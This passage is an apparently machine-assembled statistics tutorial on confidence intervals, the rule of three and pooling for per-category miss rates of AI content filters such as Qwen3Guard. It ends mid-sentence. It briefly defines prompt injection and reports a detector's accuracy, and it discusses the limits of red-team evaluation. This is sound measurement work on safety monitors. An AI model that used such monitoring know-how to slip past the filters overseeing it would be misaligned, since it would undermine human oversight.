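# Estimating the error rates of classifiers when each class has few observed errors

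## Which error rates are wanted, and why the counts are small

A content filter is a program that reads a user's request or a language model's answer and either flags it as harmful or lets it pass. Companies put such filters between their models and the public, and developers use similar classifiers to monitor what AI agents do. To learn how often a filter errs, an evaluator runs it on items that people have already labeled and counts the mistakes. An overall count combines different kinds of content. A filter may catch every request about chemical weapons in the test and still let through one hateful statement in seven. Anyone deciding whether the filter is good enough for a particular use therefore wants a separate error rate for each kind of content, or *class*. But dividing the test items among many classes leaves only a few mistakes in each, sometimes none.

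### One filter and eleven kinds of harm

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared how well 24 filters detect harmful requests. The test set holds 1,400 requests, 100 in each of 11 harm categories and 300 harmless ones. In most categories, the team wrote 30 requests by hand, took 40 from existing safety datasets and generated 30 with a language model. They paraphrased the generated requests so that the model's style would not give any filter an advantage. Two of the authors approved every item. The team also excluded borderline content, so each request is plainly harmful or plainly harmless.

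Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, had the highest detection rate. It returns one of three verdicts, which are safe, controversial and unsafe. The counts below use strict mode, in which both "controversial" and "unsafe" count as flags, and the model misses 56 of the 1,100 harmful requests. In loose mode, only "unsafe" counts as a flag, and it misses about 195. The number of errors therefore depends partly on which verdicts are chosen to count as flags.

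| Class | What it covers | Missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Dehumanising or discriminating against protected groups | 15 |
| Integrity and quality | Plagiarism, academic dishonesty, fake credentials, spam | 12 |
| Self-harm | Suicide, eating disorders, self-injury | 9 |
| Harmful manipulation | Scams, phishing, psychological manipulation, misinformation | 7 |
| Privacy | Doxxing, surveillance, stalking | 7 |
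| Physical harm | Violence, weapons, bodily injury | 2 |
| Illegal activities | Trafficking, financial crime, other unlawful acts | 2 |
| Cyber | Malware, exploits, break-ins | 1 |
| Harm to minors | Endangering or exploiting people under 18 | 1 |
| Sexual content | Explicit or non-consensual intimate material | 0 |
| CBRN | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 0 |

### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and precision

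Summing the counts across classes and adding the harmless requests gives a two-by-two table. The columns show whether a request is actually harmful, and the rows show how the filter classified it.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,044 | 0 |
| Passed | 56 | 300 |
| Total | 1,100 | 300 |

The *miss rate*, or false negative rate, is the share of truly harmful items that the filter passes, here 56 of 1,100, or 5.1%. Many authors report the complement, here 94.9%, as recall or detection rate. The *false-alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of truly harmless items that the filter flags, here 0 of 300. Both rates have a column total as the denominator. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, here 1,044 of 1,044, and its denominator is a row total.

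Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, doesn't show which of the two errors a filter makes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several language models as moderators on balanced sets of harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Their accuracies, 54% and 68%, don't show that the two models tend to make opposite errors.

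With several classes, "the error rate for hate speech" is ambiguous. It can mean the share of true hate speech that the filter passes, which conditions on the true class, or the share of items labelled hate speech that are really something else, which conditions on the predicted class. The two rates can differ widely. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured both for the labels that the social network Bluesky attaches to posts. Among labelled posts, precision was 83.7%, ranging from 93.7% for nudity down to 50.9% for rudeness. But in a random sample of all posts, the service had flagged only 22.2% of the harmful ones. Checking more labelled posts could not have revealed this low rate, because a sample of labelled posts excludes the ones the service missed.

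Precision also changes with how common harm is. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting phishing websites, gives the relation

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,r}{R\,r + F\,(1-r)}$$

where $R$ is recall, $F$ the false-alarm rate and $r$ the share of items that are harmful. For a fixed classifier, $R$ and $F$ stay where they are when $r$ falls, while precision drops. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), accordingly reports precision for assumed harm shares of 1%, 5% and 10%, and inserts the pessimistic end of the uncertainty range for both $R$ and $F$. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard, with the limits that Waibl and colleagues publish (93.4% recall, 1.3% false alarms), yields a precision of 89% when one request in ten is harmful and 42% when one in a hundred is. The perfect score in the table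 owes a lot to a test set with nearly four harmful requests for every harmless one.

The miss rate for a class is more portable because it depends on the filter and on the sort of hateful or self-harming text people write, and much less on how often they write it. But it also depends on what counts as a miss. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) evaluates a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an AI system will read. The detector labels records as safe, suspicious or malicious. Of six suspicious records, it labelled one correctly, four as malicious and one as safe. It therefore missed five of the six if any wrong label is a miss, but only one if a miss means labelling a suspicious record safe. *BELLS-O* counts any flag on a harmful request as a detection.

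False alarms are harder to break down by class, because a harmless item belongs to no harm category. The 300 harmless requests in *BELLS-O* form a single group, so they support only an overall false-alarm rate. An evaluator who wants a false-alarm rate for self-harm has to collect harmless items close to that subject, such as ordinary questions about medicine doses.

The overall error rate depends on each class's error rate and on how often each class occurs. Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, showed this for systems that read symbols on maps. Each true class has its own probability of error, and the total risk is the average of these probabilities, weighted by class frequency. If $\theta_k$ is the miss rate of class $k$ and $w_k$ is its share of harmful traffic, the overall miss rate is $\sum_k w_k\theta_k$. The 5.1% miss rate for Qwen3Guard gives all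 eleven classes equal weight. If half of a platform's harmful traffic were hate speech and the rest were spread evenly over the other classes, the same class rates would give an overall miss rate of about 9.6%.

### Why each class has so few errors

The counts are small partly because the test items are divided among many classes. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested their classifier on 2,519 harmful items. These were split into 14 categories, with requests and responses counted separately, which left between 48 and 157 items in each cell. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe responses, the classifier missed 71 harmful responses across all categories. None of these were in the fraud category, and only one was in the sexual content category.

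Drawing items at random from real traffic would make the counts even smaller, because serious harms are rare. According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), 0.15% of more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A random sample of 10,000 users would contain about 15 of them. A filter that missed 5% of such users would miss fewer than one of these 15 on average, and an evaluator would need about 130,000 users to expect ten misses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* adds that, because these events are so uncommon, small differences in how the company measures them can change the reported numbers considerably.

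Each item also needs a correct label, and for the worst content this takes expert time. The *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* tests a well-known list of security risks in language-model applications against recorded incidents, which a classifier first sorts into categories. A reviewer had to judge 1,200 incidents to measure that classifier's recall, and measuring its precision took another 323 checks by hand. Precision still went unmeasured for one group of incidents. The obstacle can also be ethical. Waibl and colleagues declined to write requests about harm to minors by hand and found too few suitable items in existing datasets, so they filled the quota for that category with generated text.

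Finally, the counts are small because good filters seldom err. ShieldGemma-2B, the weakest system in the *BELLS-O* comparison, missed about 900 of the 1,100 harmful requests, which is plenty of data for estimating its failure rates. Qwen3Guard missed only 56, which makes it hard to tell whether its miss rate on cyber requests is 0.5% or 3%, a sixfold difference in the number of harmful requests that get through.

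### From counts to rates

The usual starting point is the binomial model. Each class has a true but unknown miss rate $\theta$, and every test item from the class is an independent draw with chance $\theta$ of a miss. The probability of seeing $x$ misses among $n$ items is then

$$\Pr(X=x)=\binom{n}{x}\theta^x(1-\theta)^{n-x}.$$

Under this model, a class with a true miss rate of 2% has a 13% chance of showing no misses in 100 items ($0.98^{100}$), and a class with a rate of 1% has a 37% chance. The zeros for CBRN and sexual content therefore do not show that the filter never fails there. The items in a test set also may not be independent, as the model assumes. If many of them are near-copies of one request, the filter will tend to catch or miss them together, and 100 such items give less information than 100 independent ones.

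The natural estimate of $\theta$ is the observed share $x/n$. An estimator's *bias* is the difference between its average over repeated samples and the true value. Its *variance* measures how much it scatters around that average. The observed share has no bias, and its variance is $\theta(1-\theta)/n$. With 100 items and a true rate of 5%, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 2.2 percentage points. At a true rate of 1%, it is about one point, as large as the rate itself.

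Borrowing data from other classes reduces the variance of a class's estimated error rate but can bias it. The overall rate of 5.1% is based on 1,100 items and has a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. As an estimate for hate speech, it would be about ten points too low if the true rate is near the observed 15%. The rate observed for hate speech alone doesn't have this bias, but its standard deviation is roughly 3.6 points.

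A *confidence interval* expresses the scatter as a range. A method for 95% confidence intervals should produce ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For hate speech, Waibl and colleagues report a 95% interval that translates into a miss rate between 9% and 23%. A method's *coverage* is the share of its intervals that actually contain the true value, and with small counts it can fall well below the nominal level. Because intervals based on the normal curve lose their nominal coverage at such sample sizes, *SITO* uses the Wilson interval, as *BELLS-O* does.

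Bayesian methods give the unknown rate a probability distribution. The *prior* describes which values are plausible before the test, and the *posterior* is the distribution after it has been updated with the counts. A 95% *credible interval* contains 95% of the posterior probability, which is how most people wrongly interpret a confidence interval. The results depend on the prior, especially when there is little data. For the group of incidents without precision measurements, the OWASP analysis uses a flat prior, Beta(1,1), under which every precision from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the mean is 0.5. Without measurements to update it, the posterior is the same as the prior, so any figure computed from that 0.5 reflects only the assumption.

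### The benchmark and the world beyond it

"The true miss rate" has two meanings, which we have not distinguished so far. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates them. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of items in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is performance on all the potential items similar to those in the test, of which the benchmark is a sample.

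The choice changes the uncertainty a great deal. Waibl and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard five times over the same 1,100 requests, and its detection rate did not vary at the precision they report. Its miss rate on those requests is thus 5.1% with practically no uncertainty. For the wider population of similar requests, the 95% interval runs from 3.9% to 6.6%, and narrowing it would require new requests rather than more runs. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, points out that the usual standard error (the standard deviation of the item scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$) suits generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. A difference between two systems can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not in the wider population.

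A deployer needs the generalized figure, since users will not send the benchmark's requests. The deployer also needs the population to resemble its own traffic, which neither definition guarantees. A different mix of sources for the same eleven categories in *BELLS-O* would have produced a different miss rate. Of Qwen3Guard's 56 misses, 27 were among the 300 handwritten requests, 20 among the 380 generated ones and 9 among the 420 from existing datasets.

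The gap can be much larger between benchmarks. Ovalle and colleagues tested the same filter in the same strict mode, and it flagged 503 of 1,716 safe requests, a false-alarm rate of 29.3%. In *BELLS-O* it had flagged none of 300. They report an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 78.4%, which implies a miss rate of about 14%. Their test includes ambiguous requests that *BELLS-O* leaves out, and their policy differs from the one built into Qwen3Guard, so some of the errors are probably disagreements about what counts as harmful. An upper limit of 1.3% on false alarms was correct for plainly harmless requests but would have badly misled someone filtering ambiguous ones. Test designers sometimes widen this gap on purpose. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports results by category on cases chosen because earlier models handled them poorly, and states that the error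 rates do not represent average production traffic.

### Separate, common or in between

Even for requests just like those in *BELLS-O*, the eleven counts don't determine how much each class's estimate should depend on data from the other classes. *No pooling* estimates each class from its own items alone, which puts CBRN at 0% and hate speech at 15%. *Complete pooling* gives every class the common rate of 5.1%. *Partial pooling* moves each class's estimate from its own observed rate towards a value learned from all the classes, by an amount that depends on the data.

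Complete pooling makes sense if one process with one parameter generated all the observations, as *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) explains for repeated biological measurements. The filter's counts don't fit that assumption. Under a shared rate of 5.1%, they would scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the 15 misses on hate speech are more than four standard deviations above that. No pooling has the opposite defect, because it estimates an error rate of zero from zero misses in 100. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013), using test-coaching results from eight schools, treats the three options as one model with different values for the between-class spread, the amount by which true rates differ from class to class. No pooling sets the spread to infinity, complete pooling sets it to zero,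 and partial pooling estimates it from the data.

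## Compute an interval for one class by itself

Before borrowing from other classes, an evaluator needs to know how much a class's own count reveals. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion takes the observed share $\hat p = x/n$ and extends 1.96 standard errors to each side:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Statisticians call this the *Wald interval*. For the 15 missed hate speech requests out of 100, it gives a sensible range, from 8.0% to 22.0%. The formula estimates the standard error from the observed rate $\hat p$, so when a class has no misses, both are 0 and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, whether the class has 100 items or three. With one miss in 100, as for cyber requests, the interval extends below zero, from −1.0% to 3.0%.

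Flater (2019) warns in *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems* that users may mistake the zero width for certainty, when the estimate is very uncertain. In December 2018, the first Google result for confidence intervals on predictive value (another name for precision) used a method with this flaw.

### Intervals that still work at zero

The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but changes the standard error. For each candidate rate $\theta$, it uses the standard error that the observed share would have if $\theta$ were the true rate. The interval consists of every $\theta$ that satisfies

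$$|\hat p-\theta| \le z\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $\theta$, whose two solutions are the limits:

$$\frac{x+\tfrac12 z^2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{x(n-x)/n+\tfrac14 z^2}}{n+z^2}$$

With no misses, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, or about $3.84/(n+3.84)$.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, often called exact, uses the binomial distribution itself. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, has a probability of 2.5%. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, has a probability of 2.5%. Software computes both from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. If $B(q;a,b)$ is the value below which a Beta$(a,b)$ distribution has probability $q$, the limits are

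$$B(0.025;\,x,\,n-x+1) \quad\text{and}\quad B(0.975;\,x+1,\,n-x).$$

When there are no misses, the lower limit is 0.

The Bayesian interval also uses the beta distribution. A Beta$(a,b)$ prior has mean $a/(a+b)$ and acts like $a$ earlier misses among $a+b$ earlier items. After $x$ misses in $n$ items, the posterior is Beta$(a+x,\,b+n-x)$, and its 2.5% and 97.5% points are the limits of a 95% credible interval. The flat prior has $a=b=1$. The *Jeffreys prior* has $a=b=\tfrac12$ and puts more of its probability near 0 and 1. With no misses, statisticians usually set the lower limit of the Jeffreys interval to 0, and the table also uses 0 for the flat prior.

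| 95% interval, two-sided | 15 of 100 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 8.0–22.0% | 0–0% | 0–0% | 0–0% |
| Wilson | 9.3–23.3% | 0–16.1% | 0–3.7% | 0–1.26% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 8.6–23.5% | 0–16.8% | 0–3.6% | 0–1.22% |
| Posterior, flat prior | 9.3–23.3% | 0–16.1% | 0–3.6% | 0–1.22% |
| Posterior, Jeffreys prior | 9.0–23.0% | 0–11.7% | 0–2.5% | 0–0.83% |

With 15 misses, the choice of method hardly matters. With none, the Jeffreys limit is about a third lower than the others.

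In all these formulas, $n$ is the denominator of the rate, and it can be much smaller than the size of the test set. Flater gives the example of a test that returns only one positive result, and that result is correct. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the test's precision runs from about 3% to 100% regardless of the sample size, because precision depends only on the positive results.

### What each interval guarantees

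The Clopper–Pearson interval has the strongest guarantee, because its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate. The Wilson interval is an approximation whose coverage fluctuates around 95% and can fall below it. A credible interval's coverage depends on the prior. If true rates followed the prior, 95% of these intervals would contain the true rate on average, but coverage at any particular rate can be higher or lower. The Wald interval's coverage is only guaranteed to approach 95% as the number of items grows while the true rate stays fixed.

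Reaching that limit can take a very large sample. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated coverage directly from the binomial distribution. When the true rate is 0.5%, the Wald interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 items but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because the interval from a single error ends at about $2.96/n$, which is just above 0.5% for 591 items and just below it for 592. With 592 items, the interval therefore misses the true rate in every sample with exactly one error, and these are about 15% of all samples. Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected numbers of errors and non-errors are both at least five, but Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still fall to 87.5% under that rule.

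For a class with a true miss rate of 1% and 100 test items, the same kind of calculation gives coverage of 63% for the Wald interval, 92% for Wilson, and 98% for both Clopper–Pearson and Jeffreys. Wald coverage is low mainly because 37% of such tests show no misses.

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they find these two and the Agresti–Coull interval about equally good. The Agresti–Coull interval is the simplest of the three, since at the 95% level it amounts to adding two errors and two non-errors to the counts and then applying the Wald formula. Brown and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless someone insists on at least 95% coverage at every error rate.

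The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals can both be unreliable when the true miss rate is near zero, as it is for good filters. For large samples, Wilson coverage drops to about 84% when the true rate is near $0.18/n$, or 0.18% for 100 items, because a single chance miss is enough to push the lower limit above the true rate. This error makes a filter look worse than it is. The Jeffreys interval has a more dangerous fault, which is that its upper limit after zero errors is too low. Brown and colleagues fix this by substituting the Clopper–Pearson limit when there are no errors, which raises the upper limit for 0 of 100 from 2.5% to 3.6%. The corrected version suits an evaluator whose main concern is underestimating the miss rate.

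### Tests on simulated AI evaluations

Developers of AI evaluations have often used the Wald interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it and other methods by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy.

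At 100 items, the 95% Wald interval had 92.5% coverage. Results for the smaller sizes are plotted, and an exact calculation under the same uniform distribution gives coverage of about 50% at 3 items, 77% at 10 and 87% at 30. The bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data, also fell well short of 95%. It cannot help when there are no observed errors, because every resample of 100 correct verdicts contains only correct verdicts. Wilson and flat-prior intervals came close to 95% coverage at all four sizes.

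This design favors the flat-prior interval because the simulation draws the true accuracies from the same prior used to compute the interval, which guarantees average coverage of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew accuracies from other distributions. The credible intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this problem faded quickly as the samples grew. The design also favors the Wald interval, because few of the simulated accuracies lie within a percentage point or two of 0% or 100%, where safety filters often operate. The Wald interval's 63% coverage at a 1% miss rate is far below its simulated average of 92.5% for the same number of items.

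The more recent *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found similar results. It compared methods on synthetic and real evaluation data, partly by a score that penalizes wide intervals and intervals that miss the true value. Jeffreys and Wilson had the best scores on synthetic yes-or-no data and good coverage on both synthetic and real data. The paper's software uses Wilson because its developers wanted frequentist methods throughout.

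### The rule of three, and one-sided bounds

For a class with no misses, the practical question is usually how high the miss rate could still be. If the true rate is $\theta$, the probability of no misses in $n$ independent items is $(1-\theta)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$\theta_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

At any higher rate, a clean result would have had a chance of less than 5%. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-\theta_U)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0$, and for small rates $\ln(1-\theta)\approx-\theta$, so

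$$\theta_U\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to doctors reading about operations with no complications, provided there are more than 30 patients. The rule gives a bound of 15% for 0 of 20 (the exact bound is 13.9%), 3% for 0 of 100 (2.95%) and 1% for 0 of 300 (0.99%).

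These bounds are lower than the Clopper–Pearson limits in the table (16.8%, 3.6% and 1.22%), although both are labeled "95%". A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end, while a one-sided bound allows the whole 5% at the top. For two-sided intervals, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 3.7. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works at any confidence level instead. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula above gives a 99% bound of 4.5% for 0 errors out of 100.

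An evaluator should choose between one-sided and two-sided limits before seeing the counts. Using two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals for classes with misses and the one-sided bound for classes without any can be wrong in 5% of samples at one end and 2.5% at the other, so the guaranteed coverage is only 92.5%.

People also often misread the rule by taking 3 as a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in future data, a mistake that *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) points out. After 100 items with no misses, a flat prior on the miss rate gives a 6% chance of more than three misses in the next 100, because the next sample adds its own random variation to the uncertainty about the rate.

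### What a clean result can certify

Turned around, the same formula gives the number of items a test needs. To exclude a miss rate of $p$ at the 95% level with a clean result, the evaluator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to tests in which people try to draw harmful output from a model. Excluding a failure rate of 1% takes 299 items with no failures, and excluding 0.1% takes 2,995. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to exclude 1% but not 0.1%. A run with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 0.01% would pass them all 95% of the time.

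The absence of misses on CBRN requests in *BELLS-O* therefore excludes a miss rate of 3% but not one of 1%. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, which is just enough to exclude an overall false-alarm rate of 1%. Excluding a miss rate of 0.1% separately in each of the 11 harm categories would require almost 33,000 harmful requests, 30 times as many as the benchmark has.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's belief. Suppose the error rate must be either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result favors the lower rate, but 100 clean items multiply the odds in its favor by only about 1.65. Doubling the odds takes 138 clean items, and multiplying them by ten takes 458. A small clean sample can therefore rule out a high rate but provide little evidence about which of two low rates is correct.

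A filter will often fail a test of the minimum size even if its true miss rate is below the limit. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the rate to be excluded, it has only a 22% chance of processing 299 items without a miss. The evaluator can instead plan for 473 items and allow one miss, which also excludes 1% at the 95% level and raises the filter's chance of passing to 32%. The evaluator has to fix either plan in advance, since adding items until the result looks good changes the test's error rates.

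### Near-duplicate prompts and repeated runs

All these calculations assume that items are independent, which is false when a test set contains families of similar prompts, such as paraphrases of one request or variants of one template. The *intraclass correlation* $\rho$ measures how much verdicts within a family agree. It is 0 if verdicts within a family are no more alike than verdicts from different families, and 1 if verdicts within a family always agree.

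Suppose each verdict has variance $\sigma^2$ and each family has $m$ items. The sum of a family's verdicts has variance $m\sigma^2$ from the individual items plus $m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$ from the correlated pairs. The observed rate over $n$ items therefore has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[\,1+(m-1)\rho\,].$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing $n$ by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would give the same precision. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, so the design effect is $1+19\times0.258=5.90$, and the 2,400 answers give the same precision as about 407 independent ones.

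Near-duplicate questions can make an interval much wider. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, each underlying rule produces about 45 questions on average, and the correlation within a rule is about 0.9. The design effect is about 40, which leaves an effective sample of roughly 130 questions and widens the margin of error at 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

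Repeated runs on one prompt are also a cluster. As the number of runs grows, the effective number of observations per prompt approaches but never exceeds $1/\rho$. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. For the most consistent model, the ten ratings were equivalent to 1.12 independent ones, and extrapolating to twenty ratings raised this figure only in the third decimal place. In *BELLS-O*, Qwen3Guard had the same detection rate in all five runs, so the repeats added practically nothing to a single run. Even when verdicts vary between runs, the variation can be small. *SITO* ran 2,332 cases three times, and the decision changed for 3.2% of them.

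Readers may be unable to calculate the error rate per response from a published count of prompts, and that rate matters because users receive single responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged harmful. The exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful, so nobody can calculate the rate per response from the card. Kaur adds that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each adapted to the last answer, has run only one trial.

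The correction is harder for a class with no misses, because identical verdicts contain no information about $\rho$. The evaluator has to take $\rho$ from another class or assume an upper limit for it. Suppose that 100 items with no misses consisted of 20 families of five paraphrases. With no correlation, the one-sided bound is 2.95%. With perfect correlation, the test amounts to 0 misses in 20 and the bound is 13.9%. For a value in between, such as $\rho=0.3$, Kaur recommends modeling the correlation directly. In the *beta-binomial model*, each family has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and the bound is 4.8%. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size of 45 into the exact formula, which gives 6.4%, because the design effect is an approximation for variances.

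Bowyer and colleagues tested a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster on simulated data. They drew an overall accuracy, then an accuracy for each cluster around that value, then the answers. Intervals based on standard errors adjusted for clustering had poor coverage in small samples, as did the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which ignore clusters. Only the Bayesian model had the right coverage at every sample size. The simulation again matched the model's assumptions, although the model still did well when the overall accuracies came from a different distribution.

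A *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole families instead of single items, needs fewer assumptions about the correlation. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models playing games, its intervals for individual models were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals. But like the ordinary bootstrap, it gives an interval of zero width when no errors are observed.

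### How much the prior matters after zero errors

Bayesian estimates for a class with no observed errors depend heavily on the prior. The table shows the one-sided 95% upper bounds under four priors, along with the posterior mean for 0 misses in 100 items. The last two priors both suit someone who expected a miss rate of about 5% before the test, and they carry as much weight as 20 and 10 observed items, respectively.

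| Prior | Mean, 0 of 100 | Bound, 0 of 20 | Bound, 0 of 100 | Bound, 0 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 0.98% | 13.3% | 2.92% | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.50% | 9.0% | 1.90% | 0.64% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 0.83% | 7.4% | 2.49% | 0.93% |
| Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 0.45% | 6.4% | 1.74% | 0.62% |

With 20 items, the largest bound is twice the smallest. With 300, the prior's mean hardly matters, but its first parameter, $a$, still does. However large the sample, the bound is close to $3/n$ when $a=1$ and $1.9/n$ when $a=0.5$. The bound approaches 0 as $a$ does. Tuyl and colleagues note that, of the common priors meant to express ignorance, only the flat prior and one by Zellner give bounds that match the rule of three.

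The Jeffreys bound is too low for a safety guarantee. If the true miss rate is just above 1.9%, a test of 100 items will show no misses about 15% of the time, and each time the "95%" bound will be below the true rate. The flat prior gives a bound much closer to the exact one.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that neither of these priors is really uninformative here. Both put half their probability on rates above 50%, which is absurd for most rare events and for any content filter worth deploying. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they choose a prior with that mean and a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. With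 this prior, the bound falls to 0.11%. The prior has only as much weight as data from 28 patients, but it lowers the bound sixteenfold, so the conclusion depends largely on the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one.

Their second argument is that a cautious bound can backfire in a later calculation. One author's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one child in 250,000. With the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate, the chance that she had it is 1.8%. With the posterior mean from a prior based on expert advice, it is 5.3%. The "conservative" false-alarm rate would have made a real illness look less likely. The pessimistic precision figures in *SITO* are also cautious for someone planning how many moderators to hire, but not for someone deciding whether a flag is worth checking.

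Bowyer and colleagues instead use flat priors throughout, so that the intervals depend only on the test results. They object that a more specific prior can be arbitrary, and that the knowledge needed to choose a good one is usually missing or unreliable. That objection is persuasive for a public claim that a miss rate is below some limit, and the exact one-sided bound avoids the dispute because it needs no prior. A single number is more useful for estimating how many CBRN requests will get through, but it depends on the prior. The flat prior gives about ten per thousand, and the Jeffreys prior about five. A better prior has to rest on evidence about this filter, and the *BELLS-O* counts provide some because they include its results on the other ten classes.

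## Pool the classes with a prior estimated from the data

A class with no observed misses needs a prior, which the other classes can help estimate. *Empirical Bayes* methods use all the classes together to estimate how true miss rates vary from class to class, then use that distribution as the prior for each class, as if it had been known in advance. For Qwen3Guard, the fitted prior is close to Beta(1, 19), the prior used above for someone who expected a miss rate of about 5%, but here it is estimated from 1,100 test items.

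### The beta-binomial model

The model has two levels. Each class $k$ has a true miss rate that comes from a beta distribution shared by all classes, and its misses then follow the binomial model:

$$\theta_k\sim\text{Beta}(a,b),\qquad x_k\sim\text{Binomial}(n_k,\theta_k).$$

This is the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for families of similar prompts, with classes in place of families. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (Menssen, Kneuer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cancer studies on laboratory animals, because the rate among untreated animals differs between studies. The shared distribution assumes that the classes are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the counts, the evaluator has no reason to expect a higher miss rate for hate speech than for CBRN.

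As before, the posterior for a class with $x$ misses in $n$ items is Beta$(a+x,\,b+n-x)$. Its mean is $(a+x)/(a+b+n)$, and splitting that fraction gives

$$\frac{a+x}{a+b+n}=\frac{n}{n+a+b}\cdot\frac{x}{n}+\frac{a+b}{n+a+b}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the class's own rate, $x/n$, and the common mean, $\mu=a/(a+b)$. The weight on the common mean is $(a+b)/(n+a+b)$, which Tak, Kelly and Morris (2016) call the shrinkage factor in *Rgbp*, a software package for models of this kind. If a class has fewer than $a+b$ items, its estimate moves more than halfway from its own rate to the common mean, and if it has many more, its estimate hardly moves.

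### Fitting the prior to the eleven classes

The *method of moments* chooses $a$ and $b$ so that the model's mean and variance match those of the observed rates. With $n$ items in every class, the model gives the observed rates a mean of $\mu$ and a variance of

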